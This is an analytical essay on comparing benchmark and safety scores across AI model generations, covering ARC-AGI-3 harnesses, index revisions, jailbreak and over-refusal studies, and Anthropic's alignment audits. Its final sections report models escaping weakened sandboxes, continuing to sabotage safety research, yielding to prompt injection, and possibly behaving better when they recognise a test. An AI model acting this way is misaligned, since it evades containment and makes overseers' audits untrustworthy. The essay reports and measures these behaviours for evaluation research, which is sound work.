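
This assumption does not hold for FrontierMath. Repairing faulty problems raises scores in proportion to their size, so by the estimate above it adds only a few points to a score of 5% but about 31 to a score of 48%. A logistic scale like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index handles differences in difficulty better than subtracting scores does.

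A harness that suits one model better than the other is harder to correct for. Suppose the new test uses a harness with memory features that the developer trained only the new model to use, and the new model would have scored just 48 on the old test. The change then adds 12 points to the new model's score and 6 to the old model's, so the gain between models is 14 points on the new test but only 8 on the old test. Running only the old model on both tests cannot reveal this, so researchers have to run both models on both tests, as METR did with five models when it changed its harness.

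### ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. *Schema* (2026) describes each game as taking place on a 64 by 64 grid, where the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests, and 55 private ones for a competition. People can solve every game.

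*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring rule. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

so a model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. The maximum is 115%, for a model that beats the baseline. A level that the model doesn't complete earns nothing, and later levels count for more.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its release in March 2026 was 0.37%, or 0.50% after rescoring in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On September 3, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

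The model and the semi-private games were the same, but the harnesses differed. The Standard harness gives models from every developer the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and when a conversation grows too long, it compresses the history instead of dropping the oldest part.

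ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is the highest of six similar scores, and ARC Prize normally runs each test only once, so the gap between it and the 98.6% at maximum effort means little. At maximum effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 points. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This could be noise, or effort could affect the notes Astra keeps.

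Astra's score of 62.7% is comparable with earlier results, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with that harness, so the gain was 55 points. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% and so overstated the gain as 92 points, a mistake The Next Web admits it made.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compressed history. Astra's 98.6% is about 60 points above the higher score, so its improvement is large whichever Sol score is the baseline, though the two models played different sets of games.

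A correction based on the bridge run would still have overestimated Astra's score on the Standard harness. Sol gained 25 points from OpenAI's features, and subtracting 25 from Astra's 98.6% gives 73.6%, but Astra's actual score was 11 points lower.

### What is still abrupt

Even on the Standard harness, the record rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change". Opus 5 had already reached 30%, so Astra raised the industry's best score by 33 points and OpenAI's by 55.

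The scoring rule exaggerates these steps. Halving the number of actions on a level quadruples its score, up to the maximum, and a model that gets stuck early misses the later levels, which count most. In one public game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's harness.

The jump in the score probably comes mostly from models solving more levels, rather than from the squared penalty. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person, though it had expected them to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

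### Whether the harness is part of the system

OpenAI argues that the official harness understated what its models can do. OpenAI trains the models to keep their private reasoning during a task, and ChatGPT and Codex preserve it too. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. On this view, the official score measures performance in a setup that OpenAI's customers wouldn't normally use. OpenAI's features are also available to any developer, and they made the test cheaper. At maximum effort, Astra's run cost about $17,300 with them and $26,100 without.

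ARC Prize favors a common harness so that the benchmark measures the model's own general intelligence and not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. The Decoder describes a test in which a hand-made harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew, while the same model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Next Web reports that Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

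The test with Opus 4.6 is a strong argument against harnesses built for particular games, but a weaker one against OpenAI's features, which manage memory in general ways and contain nothing about puzzles.

The developer's harness gives the more relevant score for someone deciding whether to use a new model. A fixed harness is better for measuring how fast models improve, because otherwise improvements to the harness would be counted as improvements to the model. But a fixed harness can still favour some models. The Standard harness rewards good notes, and ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense, and used a shorthand the model had invented to track objects and plan moves. Some of the gain from 7.8% to 62.7% may come from better note-taking, which is a real skill but matters less when the harness preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes scores from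 both harnesses and labels them separately.

### Astra's apparent fall on the Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten tests. At its launch, Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1, according to The Next Web. Within days its score fell to 53 because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests. A November copy of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same model at 57, by which time the index had reached version 5.

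Artificial Analysis re-scores current models when it changes the index, which provides several bridge runs.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

All four scores fell because the new tests were harder, but Astra's fell least. Astra and Sol tied on version 4.1.1, but Astra led by 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 points on version 4.3. If we used Sol's 14-point drop to convert Astra's 53 on version 4.3 to the version 4.1.1 scale, we would estimate 67. Using Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 instead gives 65 or 66. The three estimates agree closely, but all are too high, since Astra actually scored 61.

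The difference comes from which tests changed. Version 4.3 introduced a harder edition of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, on which Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%. That test makes up 10% of the overall score, so it contributes about 1.9 points to Astra's 6-point lead. Version 4.3 also dropped a banking-support test on which Astra had scored lower than Sol. The gap between the models depends on the mix of tasks, so neither zero nor 6 points is the only correct measure of the gain.

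Version 4.2 came out the day after Astra's launch. Artificial Analysis said it had planned the changes for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. It wanted harder tasks and more private ones, and tests with private questions or answers rose from 20% to 45% of the index's weight over the two updates. These are good reasons, but choosing new tests after seeing a model's results can unintentionally bias a comparison.

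Small revisions can also matter. In August, version 4.1.1 mainly changed the AI models that grade answers and updated the banking test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points, more than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index in 2026, so a chart built from the scores published at each launch would mix results from different tests. Re-scoring the old models fixes this only while their developers keep them available.

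## Safety scores across generations of open models

Anyone can download an open model and keep a copy, so old versions stay available for testing. Researchers can test several generations with the same safety questions and scoring, so changes in the test can't explain a rise or fall in scores. Noise can still affect the scores, and successive models usually differ in other ways besides age.

### Four model lines on five tests

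In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive models from each of four lines: 01.AI's Yi, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and Google's Gemma. All 12 models answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs cover social stereotypes, and ToxiGen covers hate speech. XSTest mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Fan and colleagues asked every question with three different prompts and averaged the results.

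Each line has two steps between models, so the five tests give 40 changes in all. The changes averaged 8.00 points, ignoring direction, and 19 of the 40 (47.5%) were declines. The averages in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Step | Parameters (billions) | Average change (points) | Tests that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi to Yi 1.5 | 6 to 6 | 8.2 | 2 of 5 |
| Yi 1.5, small to large | 6 to 9 | 8.9 | 1 of 5 |
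| Qwen 1.5 to 2 | 7 to 7 | 11.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 7 to 7 | 11.7 | 5 of 5 |
| Mistral 0.1 to 0.2 | 7 to 7 | 3.7 | 3 of 5 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 7 to 7 | 3.8 | 1 of 5 |
| Gemma 1 to 2 | 7 to 9 | 6.9 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 to 3 | 9 to 12 | 9.8 | 2 of 5 |

### How much change noise would produce

To estimate how much the scores would change through noise alone, Fan and colleagues pooled the three generations of each line, separately for every test and prompt:

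p_pool = correct answers from all three generations / all answers from all three generations

They then simulated three models that each answer every question correctly with the same probability, p_pool, so any difference between their scores is due to chance. They ran the simulation 5,000 times and averaged the 40 simulated changes in each run, which gave an expected change of 2.22 points. The average change exceeded 3.30 points in only one run in a thousand.

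A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. With a pooled rate of 55%, three prompts and 200 questions, the standard error is 2.0 points for each score and 2.9 points for the difference between two scores. The average size of a normally distributed error is 0.8 times its standard error, or 2.3 points for the difference.

The observed changes are 3.6 times the size expected from noise, but that ratio is probably too high. The simulation treats the three prompts as independent, as if each model had answered 600 different questions. If a model always gave the same answer regardless of the prompt, the expected change would be about 3.8 points. The simulation also doesn't account for all the models answering the same questions. If this pairing halves the variance, as Wang found it typically does, the expected change falls from 3.8 to about 2.7 points. With these adjustments, the observed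 average would be two to three times what noise produces. Fan and colleagues accept that their reference could be too high or too low, and present the ratio as a measure of size, not as a significance test.

Four very large changes account for a third of the total, but the other 36 still average 5.9 points. Dropping any one test or model line leaves the average between 6.4 and 9.4. Some scores must therefore have really changed, though not necessarily in every line. Mistral's two steps, which are version updates rather than new generations, average less than 4 points. Noise could explain changes of that size if the three prompts mostly drew the same answers.

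### Reversals that mean little

The 47.5% share of declines doesn't show that safety often gets worse, because about half of the changes would be declines by chance if successive models were equally safe. The larger changes are more informative. Of the 25 that exceeded 5 points, 18 were improvements and 7 were declines, and the average change, counting declines as negative, was a gain of 2.3 points.

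Counting reversals has the same problem. If three generations are equally good, the middle one will have the highest or lowest score two times out of three, and the series will seem to change direction. The audit contains 20 series, one for each line on each test. Of these, 11 change direction, and chance alone would produce about 13. A lucky score for a middle model also counts twice, first as an improvement and then as a decline.

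The clearest declines came with Qwen 2.5, when scores fell from 51.3% to 24.7% on TruthfulQA and from 65.0% to 43.0% on BBQ. Across all the models, TruthfulQA scores fell by an average of 3.1 points per step, but without the Qwen 2.5 decline they rose slightly on average.

This decline may partly reflect the form of the answers, as with GPT-4's rejected programs. The audit cut every reply off after 64 tokens. For one of its three prompts, it asked the model to explain its reasoning first and took the last option letter in the reply as the answer. If a long explanation was cut off, the audit could have scored a letter from the middle of the reasoning. Fan and colleagues checked the effect of replies without a readable answer, but that check could miss truncated replies that still contained a letter.

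Other features of the audit limit how far the results apply. Only TruthfulQA was close to its standard form. The ToxiGen and XSTest versions asked yes-or-no questions and marked the answers against labels derived by a rule, which is an indirect measure of how a model responds to a harmful request. All the models ran in compressed form and answered the same fixed selection of 200 questions, so it is unknown how much another selection would have changed the scores. Fan and colleagues kept only totals, so their data do not allow a paired comparison or a count of the gains and losses behind each change, like those in the studies of small version updates.

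They conclude, with good evidence, that a safety score applies only to the model tested, and that buyers shouldn't assume the next model with the same name will score similarly.

### The Gemma study and its correction

Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Gemma models in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. A program searched for requests that would draw harmful answers from each model, and a small AI model judged the responses. Mitra ran the search three times per model with different random seeds. The attack success rate is the share of the resulting requests that drew a harmful response.

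| Model | Parameters (billions) | Attack success rate | Standard deviation over three runs | Non-refusal rate | Success rate without a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 | 21.3% | 3.7 | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 19.0% | 10.6 | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 33.7% | 1.3 | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 12.3% | 4.2 | 33.9% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable and its successor the least. Without Gemma 3, the series would look like a gradual improvement.

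The paper's first version reported much higher rates because it counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even though many were harmless. The second version, which Mitra published in November 2026, counts a response only if the judge labels it both non-refusing and harmful. This lowered the success rate for copyright violations, for example, from 100% in all four generations to between 16 and 34%. The table still lists the old figures as the non-refusal rate.

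The correction did not change the order of the models, but it weakened the evidence that Gemma 4 had become safer in general. In the first version, requests found for one generation often seemed to work on the others, except on Gemma 4. Under the stricter definition, such requests rarely worked on any generation other than the one they were found for, succeeding only 1.4 to 7.9% of the time.

### What three runs can prove

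The first version also reported p-values of 0.030 and 0.032, which would make the differences statistically significant. The test Mitra used cannot produce p-values that low with only three runs per model.

That test is a permutation test. If Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 were equally vulnerable, each of the 20 ways to assign three of the six runs to each model would be equally likely. Every Gemma 3 run (32.9 to 35.2%) was higher than every Gemma 2 run (9.7 to 30.6%). Only the reverse, with every Gemma 2 run higher, would be as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

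| Runs per model | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

The low p-values came from a programming error. A permutation test has to count every ordering of the runs that gives the observed division, but rounding differences made Mitra's program treat some of those orderings as less extreme than the observed result and leave them out. The second version does not claim statistical significance.

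With a fourth run per model, a single comparison could have reached significance at the usual 5% level. But four models make six pairs, and a standard correction for testing all six would lower the threshold to 0.0083 (0.05 divided by six). With five runs per model, a comparison could just meet that threshold.

The evidence for a reversal is still stronger than a p-value of 0.10 would imply, because that calculation leaves out the other two models. Gemma 1's average and standard deviation imply that all of its runs were below 27%, so the three highest of the 12 runs all came from Gemma 3. If the four models were equally vulnerable, the three highest runs would all belong to one model only 1.8% of the time (2/11 × 1/10). Including the case where one model has the three lowest runs doubles this to 3.6%. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because it was chosen after the results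 were known.

The last column of the first table gives firmer evidence than the three runs of the elaborate search. For that column, Mitra gave every model the same 400 requests without any search. Gemma 2 answered about 21 of them harmfully and Gemma 3 about 45. The unpaired formula from the first section gives a z-score of about 3.2 for the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and 3.5 for the fall to Gemma 4. Mitra ran this test only once per model, but at a temperature of 0, which keeps random variation in the answers small.

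None of these calculations allows for mistakes by the judge. Mitra had a larger model check 52 responses, and it confirmed 34 of the 46 that the small judge had called harmful. The two models' agreement on which responses were harmful was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 52 were top-scoring responses, not a random sample, so the error rate for the whole study is unknown. If Gemma 3's style of answer was more likely to mislead the small judge, more runs would have repeated the mistake. Automated alignment audits also depend on AI judges and share this weakness.

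Rates for individual categories also moved in opposite directions to one another. Success on cybercrime requests fell from 83% with Gemma 3 to 2% with Gemma 4. On misinformation, it rose from 17% with Gemma 2 to 80% with Gemma 3 and was still 53% with Gemma 4, the safest generation overall. Rates for single categories can vary widely between runs, though. Gemma 4's copyright rate averages 25%, but the three runs gave 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%.

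### A claim of steady improvement

In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) reports a much more regular pattern in commercial models. The study measured undesirable tendencies such as overconfidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). For each question, the model filled in a blank in a short passage by choosing one of five options, scored from 1 for the least of the tendency to 5 for the most.

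Four pairs of models allowed a comparison between an older and a newer generation.

| Older and newer model | Measures on which the newer model scored lower |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

The newer model was better on 26 of 30 measures. If each result were an independent coin toss, the chance of 26 or more favoring the newer model would be about 3 in 100,000.

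But the 30 results come from only four pairs of models, and the measures overlap. Five of the study's 14 undesirable tendencies are forms of sycophancy or deference, and another appears twice, the second time with its scale reversed. If a developer trains a model to defer less to users, that one change will lower several scores, so the drops shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

Correlation between outcomes can greatly weaken this result. If the outcomes are independent, 26 out of 30 gives a z-score of 4.0. If any two outcomes within a pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, z falls to about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If they are perfectly correlated, each pair counts as a single observation. All four pairs improved on most measures, but four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time. Bosnjakovic acknowledges that repeated scores from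 one model are correlated and that this makes the study's other p-values too low, but does not adjust the 26-of-30 result.

A count of wins also doesn't measure their size. The paper gives scores for both Claude models on four measures, and the newer model's advantage was 0.22 points on one and between 0.04 and 0.06 on the other three. The study tested each model only once, so it can't show whether differences that small would recur.

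For comparison, Bosnjakovic looked at three smaller steps between releases, where the newer model scored lower on just 12 of 22 measures, and concluded that the improvement comes with a new generation. But both groups of steps include a change in model class. One of the four generational steps goes from Sonnet to the smaller Haiku, and one of the three smaller steps goes from Haiku 4.5 to the larger Opus 4.6. Newer models from these four developers probably did improve on average, but the evidence is closer to four observations than to thirty.

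### Refusals and harm

The two versions of the Gemma paper differed because refusing a request and avoiding harm are separate things. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured 21 open models on their over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests a model refuses, and their harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe response. The correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so one is almost no help in predicting the other. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe responses to 12% of harmful ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was below 1% on both.

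Al Hasan and Biswas also found that both rates stay fairly stable within the Llama and Qwen lines, which seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues. This is partly because Llama's harmful compliance on ToxiGen was below 0.12% in every generation tested, which left almost no room to improve. The two studies also measured different things with ToxiGen. Al Hasan and Biswas measured whether models produced hateful text, while Fan and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about it. A model can apparently get worse at answering those questions without producing more hateful text. From Qwen 1.5 to 2.5, harmful compliance improved slightly, while the score in Fan and colleagues' audit fell from 71% to 62%.

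The effect of refusals is clearest in Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. The study tested eight models, an older and a newer one from each of four developers, on a fixed set of 726 requests, half with images and half without. It collected 82,256 ratings from people, who scored the responses on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful" and separately marked default refusals, in which the model declined to answer.

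Ford and colleagues report that attacks became more successful against the GPT and Claude models and less successful against Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen models. The rates in the table are recalculated from the paper's counts of ratings. "Any harm" includes responses that raters considered only mildly harmful.

| Older and newer model | Default refusals | Any harm, all responses | Any harm, refusals left out | Very or extremely harmful, all responses |
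|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 62.8% to 0.4% | 19% to 27% | 52% to 27% | 9.4% to 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 12.9% to 1.4% | 11% to 19% | 12% to 19% | 3.2% to 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 2.1% to 0.8% | 62% to 55% | 64% to 55% | 37.6% to 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 31.1% to 40.0% | 39% to 34% | 56% to 56% | 20.5% to 18.2% |

GPT-4o declined most of the time, while GPT-5 nearly always gave a fuller response, and most of those responses were harmless. GPT-5 is less safe than GPT-4o by the usual measure, but nearly all of the increase in harm comes from responses rated "mildly harmful", which rose from 4% to 14%. The share of responses in the two worst categories fell by about two-fifths. Whether GPT-5 is safer depends on how much a mildly harmful answer matters compared with a severe one.

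Qwen shows the opposite effect. The newer model's overall rate of harmful responses fell because it refused more often. When it did not refuse, 56% of its responses were harmful, the same share as for the older model. For Claude and Pixtral, every harm measure in the table moves in the same direction.

Leaving out refusals still makes the comparison somewhat unfair. GPT-5 answered nearly all of the requests, but GPT-4o answered only a minority, which may have been the most skilfully disguised. A fair comparison would use only the requests that both models answered.

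Some of the change may also come from the raters. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, so a difference in strictness between the groups would look like a difference between generations. This couldn't explain all the changes, because two families improved while two got worse, but it could account for some of the rise in "mildly harmful" ratings. A bridge run, in which the second group also rated a sample of the older responses, would have tested for this. The study is also less precise than the number of ratings suggests, because the 726 requests are 363 pairs with the same content.

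### Generation, size and design

Even a real reversal can have nothing to do with a model's generation. The Gemma models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters over four generations, and only the last two can process images. Mitra suspects that adding images disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but Gemma 4 also processes images and was the safest of the four. Mitra also considers changes in the training data or the safety training. A more capable model might give more useful answers to harmful requests, which would raise the success rate even if its safeguards were as strong as before. Every generation changed several of these things at once, so their effects can't be separated using scores from one model per generation.

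The second and third Yi models in the four-line audit are both Yi 1.5 models released at the same time, so they differ in size but not generation. Their scores differed by 8.9 points on average, slightly more than the 8.2 points between Yi and Yi 1.5 at the same size. But size cannot explain all the changes in the audit, because scores also changed by an average of 7.7 points across the five steps between models of equal size.

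*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a care robot. Among the open models, newer ones committed fewer safety violations (a rank correlation of −0.46), but so did larger ones (−0.36). If newer models also tend to be larger, each correlation partly reflects the other. A correlation of −0.46 also leaves many exceptions, so safety can improve across the industry while rising and falling within individual model lines.

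Comparing models of the same size rules out size as an explanation. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI programming agents, compares Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.8, both with 27 billion parameters, on 812 combinations of task and harness. In four runs of each, 310 combinations led to harmful behaviour only with the older model and 5 only with the newer one. Noise cannot explain a split that uneven. The improvement is large, but it covers one model line and one kind of task, and the training data and methods may have changed in many ways between the two models.

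Comparing models on the same questions matters as much as comparing models of the same size. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back advice. However, the two models had only four test scenarios in common, and properly matched data showed an improvement. The same study also found a decline from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on this measure, which held up with 30 scenarios.

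Comparing only two versions can also hide a reversal. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined how often code written by AI models works but is insecure. For Qwen and the models of two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, this gap widened in the middle of the series and then narrowed. Someone who tested only the first and last versions would have reported steady progress. The widening appeared when each model had 50 attempts at a task but not when it had one.

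*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models on 40 workplace scenarios in which breaking a rule helps the AI agent meet a target. The rate of serious violations rose in four families and fell in five. With 80 runs per model, a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 5 points, so some of the nine changes may be noise. Scores for closed models can also change unevenly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found attack success rates of 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1 on matched requests, although a different AI model carried out the attacks on Fable 5.1.

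Reversals in safety scores therefore happen, and Gemma 3 is a fairly convincing example, though there are doubts about the judge. These reversals are not evidence that newer models are generally less safe, since the larger changes in the four-line audit were mostly improvements. They also do not show that a new generation caused the change. Testing that would require models that differ only in their safety training, and developers rarely release such pairs.

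## Alignment audits of Claude models and awareness of being tested

Most of the tests of open models used fixed lists of questions or requests. Developers of commercial models also run alignment audits, which use simulated conversations to look for misbehaviour such as lying to a user, helping with fraud or bypassing a security restriction to finish a task. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, the safety and capability reports it releases with its models.

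### How an automated audit works

An audit uses three AI models. The target is the model being tested. An investigator model receives a short description of a scenario, then writes the target's instructions, acts as the user and invents the output of any tools. It can also rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour on a scale up to 10.

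For the Mythos Preview card of April 2026, Anthropic ran about 1,150 scenarios twice each, for about 2,300 sessions per model. A version of Opus 4.6 with weakened safeguards was the investigator and judge in half the sessions, and Mythos Preview itself filled both roles in the other half. The card lists 41 measures, including cooperation with misuse, deception of users, reckless use of tools, and warmth. Anthropic ran the same audit on older models, including Opus 4.6.

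Mythos Preview's rates of misuse and deception were less than half of Opus 4.6's already low rates, and it did not refuse harmless requests more often. The charts in the card include 95% intervals, which should be narrow with this many sessions. If a measure had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interval would be ±0.06 points, or ±0.09 if both runs of a scenario always got the same score. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the large drops. But with 41 measures, about two would differ significantly by chance even if the models were equally good.

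The intervals don't account for mistakes by the judge, which might also score its own answers too generously. Anthropic compared two judges and found no measure on which one rated Mythos Preview significantly worse than an older model and the other rated it significantly better. Both judges are Claude models, however, and may share blind spots. Anthropic also used Petri 2.0, its public audit tool, with judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In 362 sessions per model, an early version of Mythos Preview consistently scored at or near the top on safety.

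Mythos Preview improved on most measures but did worse than Opus 4.6 on one outside test. The testers gave each model a transcript in which an AI research assistant had already begun to undermine safety research, and measured how often the model continued to do so. Opus 4.6 continued in 3% of cases, an early version of Mythos Preview in 12%, and a later version in 7%.

### Comparisons within a card and between cards

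Comparisons within a system card are more reliable than comparisons between cards, because Anthropic reruns the older models with the same scenarios and judges. The scenarios and judges can change from one card to the next. For example, the April audit was the first to let the tested model work on real, isolated computers. A lower score in a later card could therefore come from easier scenarios or a more lenient judge. An older model that appears in both cards can serve as a bridge run to estimate the effect of such changes.

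Even within one system card, the scenarios may be more likely to expose misbehavior in some models than in others. Some of the April scenarios continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early version of Mythos Preview had misbehaved. A model that misbehaved just as often, but in other situations, would have looked safer.

In July, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 had the best overall alignment scores, cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested and was significantly less reckless, but it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5. Both the April and July comparisons found a decline in misuse, but they don't share a common scale, so they can't show whether the decline was steady or came in one or two large drops.

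The changes from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in September were mixed. On Anthropic's separate tests of harmful requests, Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often, mainly when asked about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. When it worked as an agent without the safeguards used in Anthropic's products, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. This partial reversal resembles the trade-off between refusals and harm in the open models.

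Two tests with published rates show abrupt changes. The first measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic tested models in a browser with extended thinking on and safeguards off. Attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. The rate was 29.7% for Mythos 5 but 0.9% for Sonnet 5, even though Anthropic judges Sonnet 5 less aligned overall than its recent Opus and Mythos models. A general alignment score can therefore be a poor guide to a specific weakness.

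The second test measures how often a model breaks out of a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that a model could solve most of them only by escaping.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
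|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With 1,800 scenarios, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for the two highest rates and about half a point for the others. The rate fell from 39% to 21%, and then to 3.3% in Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Both drops are too large to be noise, but the difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is too small to count as a change. The lower rates are unlikely to come from a lack of skill, because the newer Mythos models are more capable. But a model could score well because it recognised the weakened sandbox as a test.

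### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. Let a be the share of sessions that it recognises as tests. Then

audit rate = a · r_aware + (1 − a) · r_unaware

where r_aware and r_unaware are its rates of misbehaviour in sessions it does and doesn't recognise. Suppose two generations both misbehave in 10% of unrecognised sessions and 2% of recognised ones. If the older model recognises 10% of sessions and the newer one 40%, the measured rate falls from 9.2% to 6.8%. Yet both models would misbehave at the same 10% rate in real use, provided they rarely mistook it for a test.

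The simplest measure is how often a model voices a suspicion that it is being tested. The table follows this through several releases.

| Model | Voiced awareness of being tested |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 30% more than Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | More than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| Sonnet 5 | Significantly more than earlier models |
| Opus 5 | Less than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 |
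| Mythos 5.2 | More than any other recent Claude model |

The earlier rise therefore reversed with Opus 5, and Anthropic does not know why. The result also depends on the method. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that Petri data pointed in the opposite direction for Opus 4.8, though Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 escaped the sandbox about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 but voiced suspicion of being tested less often, so Mythos 5.2's more frequent suspicion is not needed to explain its low escape rate. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview with a tool that turns the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into short text descriptions. In one scenario, a simulated user asked the model to buy enriched uranium on an illegal online market. The model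 refused because of the risk of nuclear proliferation and did not mention a test, but the tool's descriptions referred to a safety evaluation.

Anthropic first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing. Of the remaining turns in the audit, 7.6% showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. About 29% of conversations contained some unspoken awareness. In a sample of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, 0.3% showed such awareness. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since ordinary coding rarely involves the dramatic situations in the audit.

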